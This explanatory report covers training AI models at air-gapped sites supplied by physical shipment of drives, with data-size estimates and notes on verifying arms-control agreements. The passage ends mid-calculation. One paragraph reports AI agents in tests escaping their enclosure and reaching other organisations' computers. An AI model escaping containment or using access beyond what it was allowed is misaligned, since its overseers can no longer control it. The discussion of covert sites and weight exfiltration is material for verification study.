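# Moving AI training data and model weights by physical shipment instead of networks

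## What does it mean to train an AI model with no network link?

Physical shipment means moving data by carrying the drives, tapes or other devices that hold it instead of sending it over a network. Engineers also call it "sneakernet", after the shoes of the person carrying the devices. A data center that trains AI models could in principle work this way. It takes in a very large body of data, computes on it for weeks or months and ends with one large set of numbers, the model's weights. If couriers or trucks carried the data in and the weights out, the building might need no outside network connection.

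### What a training run does

A training run is the computation that produces a working model from data. A language model trains on text, which software first splits into tokens, units of about four characters of English. In each step, the model predicts every token in a batch of text from the ones before it. Software then measures the error, calculates how a small change to each of the model's internal numbers would reduce it, and makes those changes. A large run repeats this step many thousands of times, with thousands of specialised chips sharing the work. Developers call this first stage pretraining, and they usually follow it with further training on smaller sets of examples or on tasks that software can score.

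The pretraining corpus is the text, images, audio or video used in this first stage. Before training, developers gather web pages, books, computer code and other material, remove duplicates and rubbish, and store the rest in a form the chips can read quickly. Gathering the material generally takes an internet connection, but training on it does not, because by then a finished copy is stored in the same building as the chips. Physical shipment is conceivable only because developers can finish collecting the data before training starts.

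A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and the full set of them is called its weights. Anyone with the weights file and suitable chips and software can run the model without the training data or the developer's consent.

A checkpoint is a saved state of a training run. It holds the model's weights at that moment and the working numbers of the optimizer, the part of the software that sets how much each weight changes at each step. Chips in a large cluster fail often enough that developers save checkpoints regularly, so that a run can resume from the last one. Because every checkpoint contains the weights, anyone who carries one away has a copy of the model as trained up to that point.

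### The network inside and the link outside

Training an AI model with no network link means training it at a site with no wide-area link, which is a network connection that leaves the site, such as leased fibre or an internet line. The site still needs a fast internal network to join its chips into a cluster, a group of machines that works as one computer. Each chip holds a share of the model or of the batch, and the chips have to exchange partial results within every step before the next can begin. Shipment can replace the wide-area link, but it cannot replace the cluster's own network. If a courier needed a day for each step's exchange, the exchanges in a run of 100,000 steps would take about 274 years.

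Security engineers call this kind of separation an air gap. *What is air gapping?*, an entry in the WhatIs.com glossary, defines air-gapping as physically removing a computer or network from any network with outside connections and making sure that it has no wireless connection either. Flinders and Smalley write in *What is an air gap?*, a guide on IBM's website, that organisations use air-gapped backups to protect things including military secrets, financial data and the systems that control water storage, nuclear power and aviation.

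People also use "air gap" loosely. TechTarget's *air gapping*, a newer version of the glossary entry, gives three usages. A total physical air gap puts the hardware in its own separate environment. An isolated system may share a rack with connected machines, but not a network. A "logical" air gap leaves everything on one network and relies on encryption and access rules to keep the parts separate. A logical air gap does not physically prevent data from leaving a building, because the cable still runs outside and an administrator can rewrite the access rules. In the strict sense, an air-gapped site is a facility whose computers have no connection to any outside network.

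Even a strict air gap can leak. The WhatIs.com entry mentions laboratory demonstrations in which researchers infected isolated machines through their sound hardware, or read screens and keyboards by bouncing a continuous radio wave off them. Such channels may matter a great deal to spies, who can use something as short as a password, but they carry too little data to supply a training site with its corpus.

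### What goes in, what stays and what comes out

At an air-gapped site, anything that would normally arrive over a network must be physically carried in. According to the glossary entry *air gap* from NordVPN, a company that sells network privacy software, data can cross only when someone copies it to a removable device and carries it over, and staff must install software updates by hand.

A site with no network link has steady traffic at its gate even if its training corpus arrives in one delivery. The corpus is the largest item to enter, and most of it can arrive before the run starts. The site also needs operating systems, drivers, the training code, and any fixes to that code that engineers find they need during the run. Chips, drives and cables wear out, so spare parts keep arriving for as long as the site operates. People go in and out every day, and guards can search them for devices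 they may be carrying but not for what they know.

Checkpoints and logs normally stay inside the site. A log records the error at each training step, hardware faults and the changes engineers made. Engineers use both to keep the run going, and nobody outside needs them for that purpose, though an inspector might need them to check compliance with an agreement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists inspections of developers, including audits of documents and training transcripts, among the ways to check compliance with a future agreement on AI. The operator decides whether checkpoints stay inside, since a checkpoint fits on the same kinds of drive as any other file.

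The finished weights may leave the site if the operator wants to run the model elsewhere. Results such as test scores, scientific findings or the model's answers to questions may also leave, and these are small. An operator could also keep the weights on site, run the model on the chips that trained it, and let only the answers out. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that nobody can recall weights once they have left a provider's control, which is why they matter most to everyone else.

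An honest operator might choose an air gap to protect model weights from theft or to contain its AI systems, so an air gap is not by itself evidence of a violation. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcaster Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American AI companies. He does not document a case, but companies and governments have an obvious motive to guard against such theft. On containment, Biometric Update recounts how, during a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their enclosure and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its own systems under evaluation had reached other organisations' computers after a configuration error gave them internet access. A cluster with no wide-area link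 would have blocked that route.

### Why arms control raises the question

The concern in arms control is that a state will promise to limit its AI work and then secretly break the promise. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain why such promises need checking. States may come to share an interest in restraint if advanced AI makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build or escapes human control. But a state that holds back alone could fall behind its rivals, so it is unlikely to do so unless it can confirm that they are holding back too. Wasil and colleagues say a warning sign should be reliable and should come early, before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

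What an agreement would limit is undecided, and the choice determines which flows into and out of the site matter to an inspector. Wasil and colleagues discuss a cap on the computation in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. They put the largest runs as of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP. A breach of such a cap happens entirely inside the building, and the evidence for it is in the logs, the chips and the power supply. Wasil and colleagues also mention rules on the kinds of data that developers may train on, for which the incoming data matters. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that a model must pass safety tests before wide release. That rule concerns the weights, and it fails if a copy of them leaves the site before the tests.

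In 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also suggested that developers follow common limits, set partly in terms of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He did not say what the first limit should be, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. That year, more than two dozen academics proposed a ten-year stop to the training of new frontier models, during which manufacturers would make only chips that run existing models. Two of the academics, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

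A covert run is the hard case for all of these. A state could secretly build a data center and train a model there beyond the agreed limit. A verifier could look for a wide-area link, among other things, because somebody has to lay the fibre or lease it out, and somebody has to carry the traffic. Baker and colleagues count signals intelligence, the interception of communications, among the ways states could look for violations. Without a link, the site's bulk data can't be intercepted this way, though people there may still use telephones.

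A large cluster with no network link can still be detected. It draws a great deal of electricity and gives it off as heat, and Wasil and colleagues list energy monitoring and satellite infrared imaging among their ten methods, along with customs records, financial records and whistleblowers. The ten do not include monitoring outside network lines, so on their account a verifier who couldn't monitor the network would lose a useful clue but keep the main ones.

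### No agreement is in force

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits AI model training, so nobody is inspecting data centers to enforce one. Nautilus reports that the governments of the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

The two governments do talk about AI. In September they agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). They also discussed an emergency channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) When the two presidents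 met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but made no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The US Treasury Secretary said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement that included this. Even a signed version would have covered only the military use of AI, not training.

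Wider diplomacy has come no closer. The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed in November, covers supply chain security, including the theft and smuggling of AI technology. In Geneva, countries discussed autonomous weapons for a week and agreed to two more years of talks. That forum works by consensus, so any country can block a result, as Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains. Britain wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on human control of AI at a summit in November 2027, but President Trump has dismissed any need for international guardrails, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

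The closest thing to a rule with an outside check is an accord between the White House and six American companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor of model safety by the end of the year. An auditor that a company hires and pays is quite different from a foreign inspector at the facility, and the accord doesn't bind any other country. The inspection arrangement described below is therefore only a proposal, which no government has adopted.

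### Covert sites and declared sites

Under such an arrangement, a declared site would be a data center that a state has reported and opened to checks, and a covert site would be one it has not reported. No such agreement exists today, so no data center is a declared site in this sense.

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work by how the chips are used. Inspectors would check that declared uses match what the state says and that there are no undeclared uses. An undeclared use can take place in a hidden data center, or in a declared one if the operator fits a secret run in among the permitted work. For the movement of drives, it is more useful to divide the work by building, because what inspectors can do depends on whether they know where the building is.

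A verifier looking for a covert site has a whole country to search and no address. Drives shipped to the site travel among all the country's other parcels and trucks, so a delivery helps the verifier only if some record of it stands out enough to lead to a location. The air gap makes the search harder because it removes a network link that the verifier might have traced.

At a declared site, whose location is known, inspectors have to make sure that no data enters or leaves unseen. The operator might bring in training data for an unreported run, or send weights out before the tests that the agreement requires. If the site has a wide-area link, inspectors could install a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable so that they can check it, but the tap would miss drives carried in or out by hand. If the site has no wide-area link, inspectors only have to check what passes through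 the doors. An air gap could therefore make a declared site easier to monitor, even though it makes a covert site harder to find.

A state with both declared and covert sites could prepare a corpus at a declared site and train on it at a covert one, or move a checkpoint between them. A drive missing from the declared site's inventory might then be the earliest sign that the covert site exists.

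## How much data goes into a training run, and how much comes out?

The training text for one large language model takes up tens of terabytes, and the largest corpora developers have described would take up between 100 and 200. The finished weights are much smaller, from about half a terabyte to a few terabytes. Video takes up far more space than text, about a petabyte per million hours. Checkpoints can add up to tens of petabytes over a run, but the operator writes them to storage inside the building and can delete most of them.

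The amount of data that goes into and comes out of a training run determines whether a site's data fits in a suitcase or fills a truck, and it affects the trail that the delivery leaves. Each estimate below is a short multiplication, and developers have published enough figures to check many of them.

### Text

The size of a text corpus is the number of tokens multiplied by the space that each token takes:

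bytes = tokens × bytes per token

If a developer stores the text itself, each English letter takes one byte, so a token of about four characters takes about four bytes and 15 trillion tokens take about 60 TB. The four-byte estimate works best for English, because Greek and Cyrillic letters take two bytes each and most Chinese characters take three.

Developers often store a training corpus as numbers, replacing each token with its position in the model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens that the model can read. Two bytes can represent 65,536 positions, which is enough for a short vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The smallest has a vocabulary of 64,256 tokens, so two bytes per token are enough, and at that rate 15 trillion tokens would take 30 TB.

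The other five models in that family use a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses one of about 128,000, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Two bytes are too few to number every token in either vocabulary, so programmers normally use four, the next size that computers handle directly. At four bytes each, 15 trillion token numbers take 60 TB, as much as the text they represent.

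FineWeb-2, a collection of web pages in more than 1,000 languages, takes up about 8 TB compressed and holds roughly 3 trillion tokens, according to *EngGPT2* (2026). That is about 2.7 bytes per token, so 15 trillion tokens would take 40 TB at the same rate. This is a rough estimate because the rate will differ for a corpus with a different mix of languages.

### How the rule compares with published corpora

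FineWeb, a cleaned collection of English web pages, is one of the best-known public corpora. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that it held 15 trillion tokens, drawn from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), which would be 74 TB of raw text at four bytes per token. The same paper describes a collection of computer code and related files that holds approximately 250 billion tokens in about 880 GB, or about 3.5 bytes per token, close to the rule of four.

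The K2 Team's released data is harder to reconcile with the rule. Four of the team's models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, which would be 88 TB of raw text, but the released datasets total only 21.6 TB. If they held the whole corpus, each token would take about one byte, far less than in FineWeb-2. They more likely hold only part of it. The team also trained on public sources, which it describes separately, and AI models wrote about 10 trillion of the tokens.

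A token count also depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits the text. The language model Motif 3 was trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens. Its tokenizer can treat several consecutive words as a single token, so it needs fewer tokens for the same text. *Motif 3* (2026) estimates, from samples of English, Korean and mathematics, that other models' tokenizers would have counted more than 15 trillion. If those other tokens average four bytes, the corpus is at least 60 TB, while the simple rule applied to 12.5 trillion tokens would give 50 TB.

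In reports from 2025 and 2026, the largest training corpus is about five times the size of the smallest. SKT, a South Korean telecommunications company, trained A.X K2 on approximately 8.2 trillion tokens, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Moonshot, a Chinese developer, used 15.5 trillion for a trillion-parameter model, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). DeepSeek used 33 trillion for the larger of its two V4 models. It then used 45 trillion, some of them from images and other media, for the model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

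| Model | Year | Tokens used in pretraining | Size at 4 bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 8.2 trillion | 33 TB |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion | 50 TB (over 60 TB after adjustment) |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 2026 | 15.1 trillion | 60 TB |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 62 TB |
| K2-Horizon, four smaller models | 2026 | 22 trillion | 88 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 132 TB |
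| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 45 trillion | 180 TB if all of it were text |

These counts are the number of tokens the model processed, which can include the same text more than once. Only the distinct text has to reach the site. In the recent reports, the number of tokens processed is close to the size of the corpus. DeepSeek describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens and processed 32 trillion and 33 trillion in its two runs. The K2 Team's four smaller models processed 21.9 trillion tokens from a corpus of 22 trillion.

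Later training adds less data than pretraining. After pretraining its largest model, the K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data to improve the model and teach it to handle longer documents. It then used 330 billion tokens of worked examples. Together these would take about 9 TB as raw text, adding 15% to the pretraining corpus.

Engineers reportedly carried 80 TB of data to Malaysia on hard drives. If all of it were text, it would come to about 20 trillion tokens at four bytes per token.

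### How fast corpora grow

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that training sets for language models are growing 3.7-fold a year and that the largest hold tens of trillions of words. According to Our World in Data (2026), Epoch counts each data point once, however many times the model sees it, which is the right way to count data for shipment.

Epoch's table of models, which runs to August 2025, shows how much training corpora have grown. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on 370 billion tokens, or about 1.5 TB of raw text. By April 2025 Alibaba was using 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 model, almost 100 times as many. Growth between these two models works out to about 2.5-fold a year, slower than the trend Epoch fits to the whole field.

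Published corpora have since grown even more slowly. If the largest had grown 3.7-fold a year from Qwen3's size, it would have passed 200 trillion tokens by September 2026, when DeepSeek reported 45 trillion. Many leading developers no longer publish their counts, so some may be using far more. Epoch's table lists 150 trillion for one of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-120b, but that figure is doubtful because the table lists only 23 trillion for the smaller model OpenAI released the same day.

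The supply of public text may also limit the size of a training run's data. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) estimates the effective stock of public text written by people at around 400 trillion tokens and gives 2028 as the median year in which developers will have used all of it. That stock would take about 1.6 PB as raw text, so a run that uses only public text written by people should stay below roughly that size. Developers can go beyond it with private documents, synthetic text, images or video.

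### Raw crawls and synthetic text

A site that received unfiltered web pages would take in much more. Common Crawl holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, according to Epoch. An English token is about three-quarters of a word, so every 100 trillion words take roughly 530 TB as plain text. The archived pages also contain layout code, which makes the files larger.

Most of that material never reaches a model. If the archive holds 300 trillion words, or 400 trillion tokens, FineWeb keeps less than 5% of them. Filtering removes duplicates, junk, and pages in languages other than English. It needs ordinary computers and an archive that anyone can download, so a developer can do it anywhere before moving the corpus.

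Much of the filtering is also already done. The makers of Motif 3 took about 70% of their corpus from a collection that the chip company Nvidia published, and SKT used some of the same data for A.X K2. A site could therefore train on mostly public files, and finding them on a drive would not by itself show what they were for.

A site can reduce the data it has to bring in by running a model there to generate synthetic text. The K2 Team's pretraining corpus includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, which would take 40 TB as raw text. A site that generated those tokens itself would only need to bring in the remaining 12 trillion, about 48 TB, plus the generating model's weights. SKT used both open-source models and its own to generate synthetic data.

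The saving requires extra computing time, since the chips that write the text can't train on it at the same time. Training on mass-produced machine text can also degrade a model, so DeepSeek removes such text from its web data. Developers who use synthetic text on purpose control what the model writes and check the results, so the K2 Team's success with 10 trillion tokens is consistent with DeepSeek's caution.

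### Images, audio and video

For recorded media, size depends on playing time and on the bit rate, the number of bits that the file uses for each second:

bytes = seconds × bits per second ÷ 8

An hour of video at 2.5 megabits per second, a modest rate for streaming, takes up 3,600 × 2,500,000 ÷ 8 bytes, or about 1.1 GB. One million hours takes up about 1.1 PB, nearly 19 times as much as 15 trillion tokens of raw text.

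The gap is wide because video uses many bytes to convey each word. Someone talking at 150 words a minute says about 9,000 words in an hour, which take up about 48 KB as text. Video of the same hour takes more than 20,000 times as much space. Most of the extra bytes record what the scene looks like, which is what a video model is meant to learn.

In 2025 Meta described V-JEPA 2, a model that learns to predict missing or future parts of a scene, and said it had trained the model on more than a million hours of video. At 2.5 megabits per second, that is at least 1.1 PB. The model's input frames are only a few hundred pixels wide, so the operator could store smaller copies. At a fifth of the bit rate, a million hours would take about 0.2 PB.

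Nvidia collected much more for Cosmos, its family of models that generate video of physical scenes. Its 2025 paper described about 20 million hours of raw video, which would take up 22 PB at 2.5 megabits per second. The real figure was probably higher, because the footage ranged from high definition to 4K and sharper video needs a higher bitrate. Nvidia then cut the footage down to about 100 million short clips for pretraining. If the clips averaged ten seconds, they totaled about 280,000 hours, or 0.3 PB at 2.5 megabits per second and 1.3 PB at 10. Filtering therefore matters for video as it does for web pages, because the training clips may have taken up less than a tenth of the space of the raw video.

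Still image datasets fall between text and video in size. Epoch's table lists 400 million images for CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021 that matches pictures to captions, and 1.6 billion for ALIGN, a similar model that Google built in the same year. Assuming an average of 100 KB per image, those sets take up 40 TB and 160 TB. Both models are old, but a large image collection is comparable in size to a large text corpus.

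Audio is lighter. A million hours of speech at 64 kilobits per second, roughly telephone quality, takes about 29 TB.

These differences make token counts misleading for models trained on several media. For image tokens, the operator has to store the image itself or a processed form of it, not four bytes per token. DeepSeek's 45 trillion multimodal tokens could therefore take well over 180 TB, depending on how many come from images.

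### Weights

The size of the finished model depends on how many bits the developer uses for each parameter:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has about 1.05 trillion parameters. Its weights take up 2.1 TB at 16 bits per parameter, a common setting for training and release. They take up 1.05 TB at 8 bits and 0.53 TB at 4 bits. Using fewer bits means rounding each weight more coarsely, which can make the model somewhat less accurate. Some developers limit the drop in accuracy by rounding during the last stages of training so that the model adapts to it, as DeepSeek did for most of V4's weights.

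The sizes of the K2 Team's six releases match the formula almost exactly. The largest model has 379 billion parameters, so at 16 bits the formula gives 758 GB, which is the size the team lists. The smallest has 1.08 billion parameters and takes 2.2 GB. Model names are a less reliable guide to parameter count. The team calls its largest model 375B, and its 32B model has 34.8 billion parameters.

At lower precision, the formula gives a minimum size. Moonshot's newest model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3* (2026), and would take 1.4 TB at 4 bits each. Its download is 96 files of about 17 GB each, or roughly 1.6 TB. Part of the difference comes from the number format, which groups the parameters in blocks of 32 and stores a scaling factor with each block. If each factor takes 8 bits, it adds a quarter of a bit per parameter and brings the total to about 1.5 TB.

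Most of the rest comes from parts of the model that Moonshot did not shrink. A list accompanying *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, a repackaged version of the model, shows that 247,296 of the model's 249,694 blocks of weights use 4 bits per weight. The other 2,398, including the parts that process images, use more.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but, like many large models, uses only some of them, 104 billion, for any one token. Developers call this design a mixture of experts, because each token passes through a few of the model's many sub-networks, or "experts". It saves computation but does not shrink the file, because different tokens use different experts. Anyone who wants to run the model elsewhere has to move all of its parameters.

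An operator that releases only a model's answers needs to move even less data. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to 4 GB of text.

### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is much larger than the finished weights, because it also holds the optimizer's working numbers. The K2 Team used an optimizer called AdamW, which keeps two numbers for every parameter. At each step, software works out the gradient *g*, which measures how much the error would change if the parameter changed slightly. AdamW then updates two running averages:

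*m* = 0.9 × (old *m*) + 0.1 × *g*

*v* = 0.95 × (old *v*) + 0.05 × *g*²

The first average, *m*, tracks the direction in which the parameter should move, and the second, *v*, tracks how large the gradients have been. The optimizer moves the parameter in proportion to *m* ÷ √*v*. Dividing by √*v* cancels the gradients' overall size, so a parameter whose gradients keep changing direction moves in smaller steps than one whose gradients stay steady. The constants 0.9 and 0.95 are the K2 Team's settings. A run resumed without the two averages would have to build them up again.

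During training, developers usually store each weight at 32 bits, or four bytes, because a step may change it by so little that the change would be lost to rounding at 16 bits. Each of the two running averages takes another four bytes, so a checkpoint needs about 12 bytes per parameter, six times as much as the finished weights at 16 bits. A checkpoint for a model with 1.05 trillion parameters takes 12.6 TB. One for the K2 Team's largest model, whose working weights are also kept at 32 bits, would take about 4.5 TB.

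Checkpoints are smaller with Muon, the optimizer DeepSeek used for most of V4's parameters, than with AdamW. Muon keeps one running average per parameter, so a checkpoint takes about eight bytes per parameter. Each checkpoint of the larger V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, would take about 13 TB instead of 19 TB.

Frequent checkpoints add up. An operator that saved a 12.6 TB checkpoint every hour for 90 days would write 2,160 of them, about 27 PB in all. That is hundreds of times the size of the text corpus, but hardly anyone would keep them all.

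The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and deleted older ones over time, usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps. Pretraining its largest model took 450,000 steps, so it would have produced about 1,800 checkpoints. At 4.5 TB each, they would fill about 8 PB in total. Keeping only one for every 5,000 steps would leave about 90 checkpoints, or about 0.4 PB.

Operators need the recent checkpoints because training goes wrong. In the K2 Team's largest run, the error often jumped, and the team's software restarted from the latest checkpoint. Forty times, that failed and the team went back to an earlier one. The furthest it went back was 4,217 training steps, or about 17 saves. Keeping that many full checkpoints would take roughly 80 TB, or a little over 200 TB for a model with 1.05 trillion parameters. A second copy, in case a storage system fails, would double these amounts.

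The K2 Team sent its second copies to Amazon S3, a cloud storage service that requires a network connection. An air-gapped site could store them on another system in the same building instead. In the last step of pretraining, the K2 Team averaged several late checkpoints to get a better model, using only files already on the cluster.

Some developers publish checkpoints from training. The K2 Team released 68 for its largest model so that researchers could study how it learned. If each is the same size as the final 758 GB file, they total about 52 TB, close to the size of the training corpus.

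An unfinished run can also move to another building as a file of just its weights, which can be a sixth of the size of a full checkpoint or smaller. Halfway through its largest run, the K2 Team changed the mix of training data, discarded the optimizer's stored values and resumed from the weights alone. It raised the learning rate gradually over the next 1,000 steps, and training continued for another 240,000. Anyone checking whether a state has moved a run between sites should therefore count files of weights as well as full checkpoints.

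### Logs and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and software scores the results. The K2 Team, for example, trained separate versions of its largest model in areas such as web search, office work and scientific reasoning, then merged them. The model itself generates most of the data for this stage on site.

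The records of these attempts are mostly text. An attempt of one million tokens, about the longest that current models can handle, takes 4 MB, so a million such attempts would take 4 TB. Records that also keep the state of the computer the model was working on, as Moonshot's system did for Kimi K3, can be much larger, depending on the task.

The inputs to this stage are the tasks and the software that scores them. Some tasks need more, such as a copy of a search engine's index or a set of programs for the model to repair. These can be large, but like the corpus, they only need to be delivered once.

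Ordinary training logs are small. If the software recorded 1,000 four-byte measurements at each of the 450,000 steps in the K2 Team's largest run, the log would take up 1.8 GB. If the operator agreed, an inspector could take a complete copy away on a memory stick to check the run against it.

### Low, middle and high cases

In the low case, a site trains on as much text as SKT used for A.X K2, stored compressed, and sends out a model with 1.05 trillion parameters at 4 bits each. In the middle case, it trains on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, stored as raw text, and sends out a model of the same size at 16 bits per parameter. In the high case, it takes in 45 trillion tokens of raw text and a million hours of video, and sends out a model as large as Kimi K3 at 16 bits per parameter.

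A site could fall outside this range. Its intake would be lower if it generated synthetic text on site, and would exceed 20 PB if it took in unfiltered video on the scale that Nvidia collected for Cosmos. A few large hard drives could hold the low case, but that much video would probably need a truck. The table leaves out software, tasks and logs, which are small in most runs. Its last row shows one full checkpoint, which stays on site unless the operator moves the run.

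| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 8.2 trillion tokens, compressed | 33 trillion tokens, raw text | 45 trillion tokens, raw text, and 1 million hours of video |
| Data that enters | 22 TB | 132 TB | 1,300 TB (1.3 PB) |
| Finished model | 1.05 trillion parameters at 4 bits | 1.05 trillion parameters at 16 bits | 2.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits |
| Weights that leave | 0.5 TB | 2.1 TB | 5.6 TB |
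| Bytes in for each byte out | about 40 | about 60 | about 230 |
| One full checkpoint (12 bytes per parameter) | 12.6 TB | 12.6 TB | 34 TB |

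## How much can drives carry, and how fast?

The 132 TB of text in the middle case fits on two solid-state drives, which store data in memory chips and have no moving parts. The two drives weigh about a third of a kilogram. Ten petabytes fits on 82 such drives, which weigh about 14 kg, so weight is seldom the problem. The time until the data is usable depends on the journey and on the copying at each end. Copying can take longer than the journey if the operator can plug in only a few drives at a time.

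The standard way to compare a shipment with a network line is its effective bandwidth:

effective bandwidth = bytes delivered ÷ (loading time + travel time + unloading time)

Loading means copying the data onto the drives, and unloading means copying it off. Multiplying the result in bytes per second by eight gives bits per second, the usual unit for network lines. This measure doesn't reflect that a network delivers data continuously from the first second, while a shipment delivers nothing until the drives arrive.

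### Terabytes by post in 2002

*TeraScale SneakerNet* (Gray, Chong and colleagues, 2002) describes how Jim Gray's group at Microsoft tried to send 10 TB of astronomy and map data to other researchers. The group's connections to those researchers ran at between 1 and 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s), so sending a single terabyte took from a day to three months.

Tape was the standard medium for shipping data at the time, but it was slow and unreliable. At 6 MB/s, writing a terabyte took 46 hours and reading it back took another 46, while the parcel spent 24 hours in the post. Gray and colleagues put the effective bandwidth at 18 Mbit/s. When the group tried to move a 5 TB database between two data centers on tape, it could write all the tapes but never managed to read them all. It finally moved the data on a portable set of disks.

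Bare disks were faster, but the recipient needed the right connector, file system and settings to use them. So Gray and colleagues proposed posting a whole computer with seven disks, which the recipient could plug into an ordinary network socket. It weighed just under 14 kg and held about a terabyte. Copying took 19 hours in all and shipping took 24 hours, for an effective bandwidth of 52 Mbit/s.

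Gray and colleagues suspected that by the time gigabit connections became common, researchers would be moving petabytes and would still need to ship them. Sending a petabyte over a line of 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) does take 116 days if the sender can use 80% of the line's capacity.

### Drives and tapes on sale in 2026

A data-center solid-state drive in the 2.5-inch size that many servers accept can now hold 122.88 TB. StorageReview lists one, the D5-P5336 from the American maker Solidigm, at 166.4 grams, with top speeds of 7 GB/s for reading and 3 GB/s for writing. In July 2025 the Japanese maker Kioxia (2025) announced the LC9, a 245.76 TB drive that reads at up to 12 GB/s, according to StorageReview, but writes no faster than Solidigm's. Blocks and Files' *Kioxia unveils highest capacity SSD at 245.76 TB* reports that a 128 TB drive from another maker, Phison, writes at 3.2 GB/s,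 so about 3 GB/s is typical of drives this large.

These drives write slowly because they reach their large capacities by storing four bits in each memory cell, and setting a cell to one of sixteen levels takes longer than reading it. As makers increase capacity without increasing write speed, each drive takes longer to fill.

Magnetic tape is still sold for archives. LTO-10, the current generation of the main format, stores 30 TB on a cartridge and runs at 400 MB/s, according to Spectra Logic's *LTO 10 Tape Drive Datasheet*. Fujifilm planned to ship a 40 TB cartridge for the same drives from January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fujifilm to begin shipping 40TB Ultrium tape cartridges in January 2026*. HPE also sells a smaller tape drive that runs at 300 MB/s.

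Tape makers also advertise much larger capacities, such as the 100 TB that IBM gives for the 40 TB cartridge. These figures apply only if the data compresses to 40% of its size. Plain text may compress that much, but video and already compressed text will hardly shrink, so the smaller "native" capacity is safer for planning.

For hard disks, which store data on spinning magnetic platters, 30 TB and 250 MB/s are reasonable round numbers for a recent large drive. The table uses them alongside the makers' figures and assumes the 40 TB tape runs at the full 400 MB/s.

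| Device | Capacity | Time to fill one | Time to read one | Number needed for 10 PB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidigm D5-P5336 | 122.88 TB | 11.4 hours | 4.9 hours | 82 |
| Kioxia LC9 | 245.76 TB | 22.8 hours | 5.7 hours | 41 |
| LTO-10 tape | 40 TB | 27.8 hours | 27.8 hours | 250 |
| Hard disk (round numbers) | 30 TB | 33 hours | 33 hours | 334 |

Solid-state drives are much lighter than hard disks of the same total capacity. Solidigm claims its drives hold up to 13.7 times as much data per gram, according to Mouser's distributor listing, *Solidigm D5-P5336 Solid-State Drives (SSDs)*. At that ratio, the hard disks for 10 PB would weigh almost 190 kg. Moving 20 PB of unfiltered video would take hundreds of hard disks and probably a truck, but the same data fits on 163 of the 122.88 TB solid-state drives, which weigh about 27 kg without packaging.

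The drives are also expensive. Simplified Computers' *SOLIDIGM D5-P5336 122.88 TB Solid State Drive*, a retail listing from May 2026, gives a price of 57,959.99 without naming the currency. It is probably in US dollars, because TweakTown's *Solidigm D5-P5336 122.88TB Enterprise SSD Review* showed the 61.44 TB model at $26,285 that month, a similar price per terabyte. If so, the 82 drives needed for 10 PB would cost about $4.75 million. A large buyer would presumably pay less, and the drives can be reused for another delivery or as storage at the destination.

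### Ten petabytes in two days

An operator moving 10 PB by courier to a site two days away would need 82 of the 122.88 TB Solidigm drives (10,000 TB ÷ 122.88 TB = 81.4, rounded up).

Filling one 122.88 TB drive at 3 GB/s takes about 41,000 seconds, or 11.4 hours. Filling all 82 at once takes the same time, but the storage that feeds them has to deliver 246 GB/s, or almost 2,000 Gbit/s. The operator therefore needs a large storage system at the sending end as well as the drives.

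The journey takes 48 hours. Unloading, again with all the drives running at once, takes 122.88 TB ÷ 7 GB/s, or 4.9 hours. The total is about 64 hours, or 231,000 seconds, and 10 PB is 8 × 10^16 bits, so:

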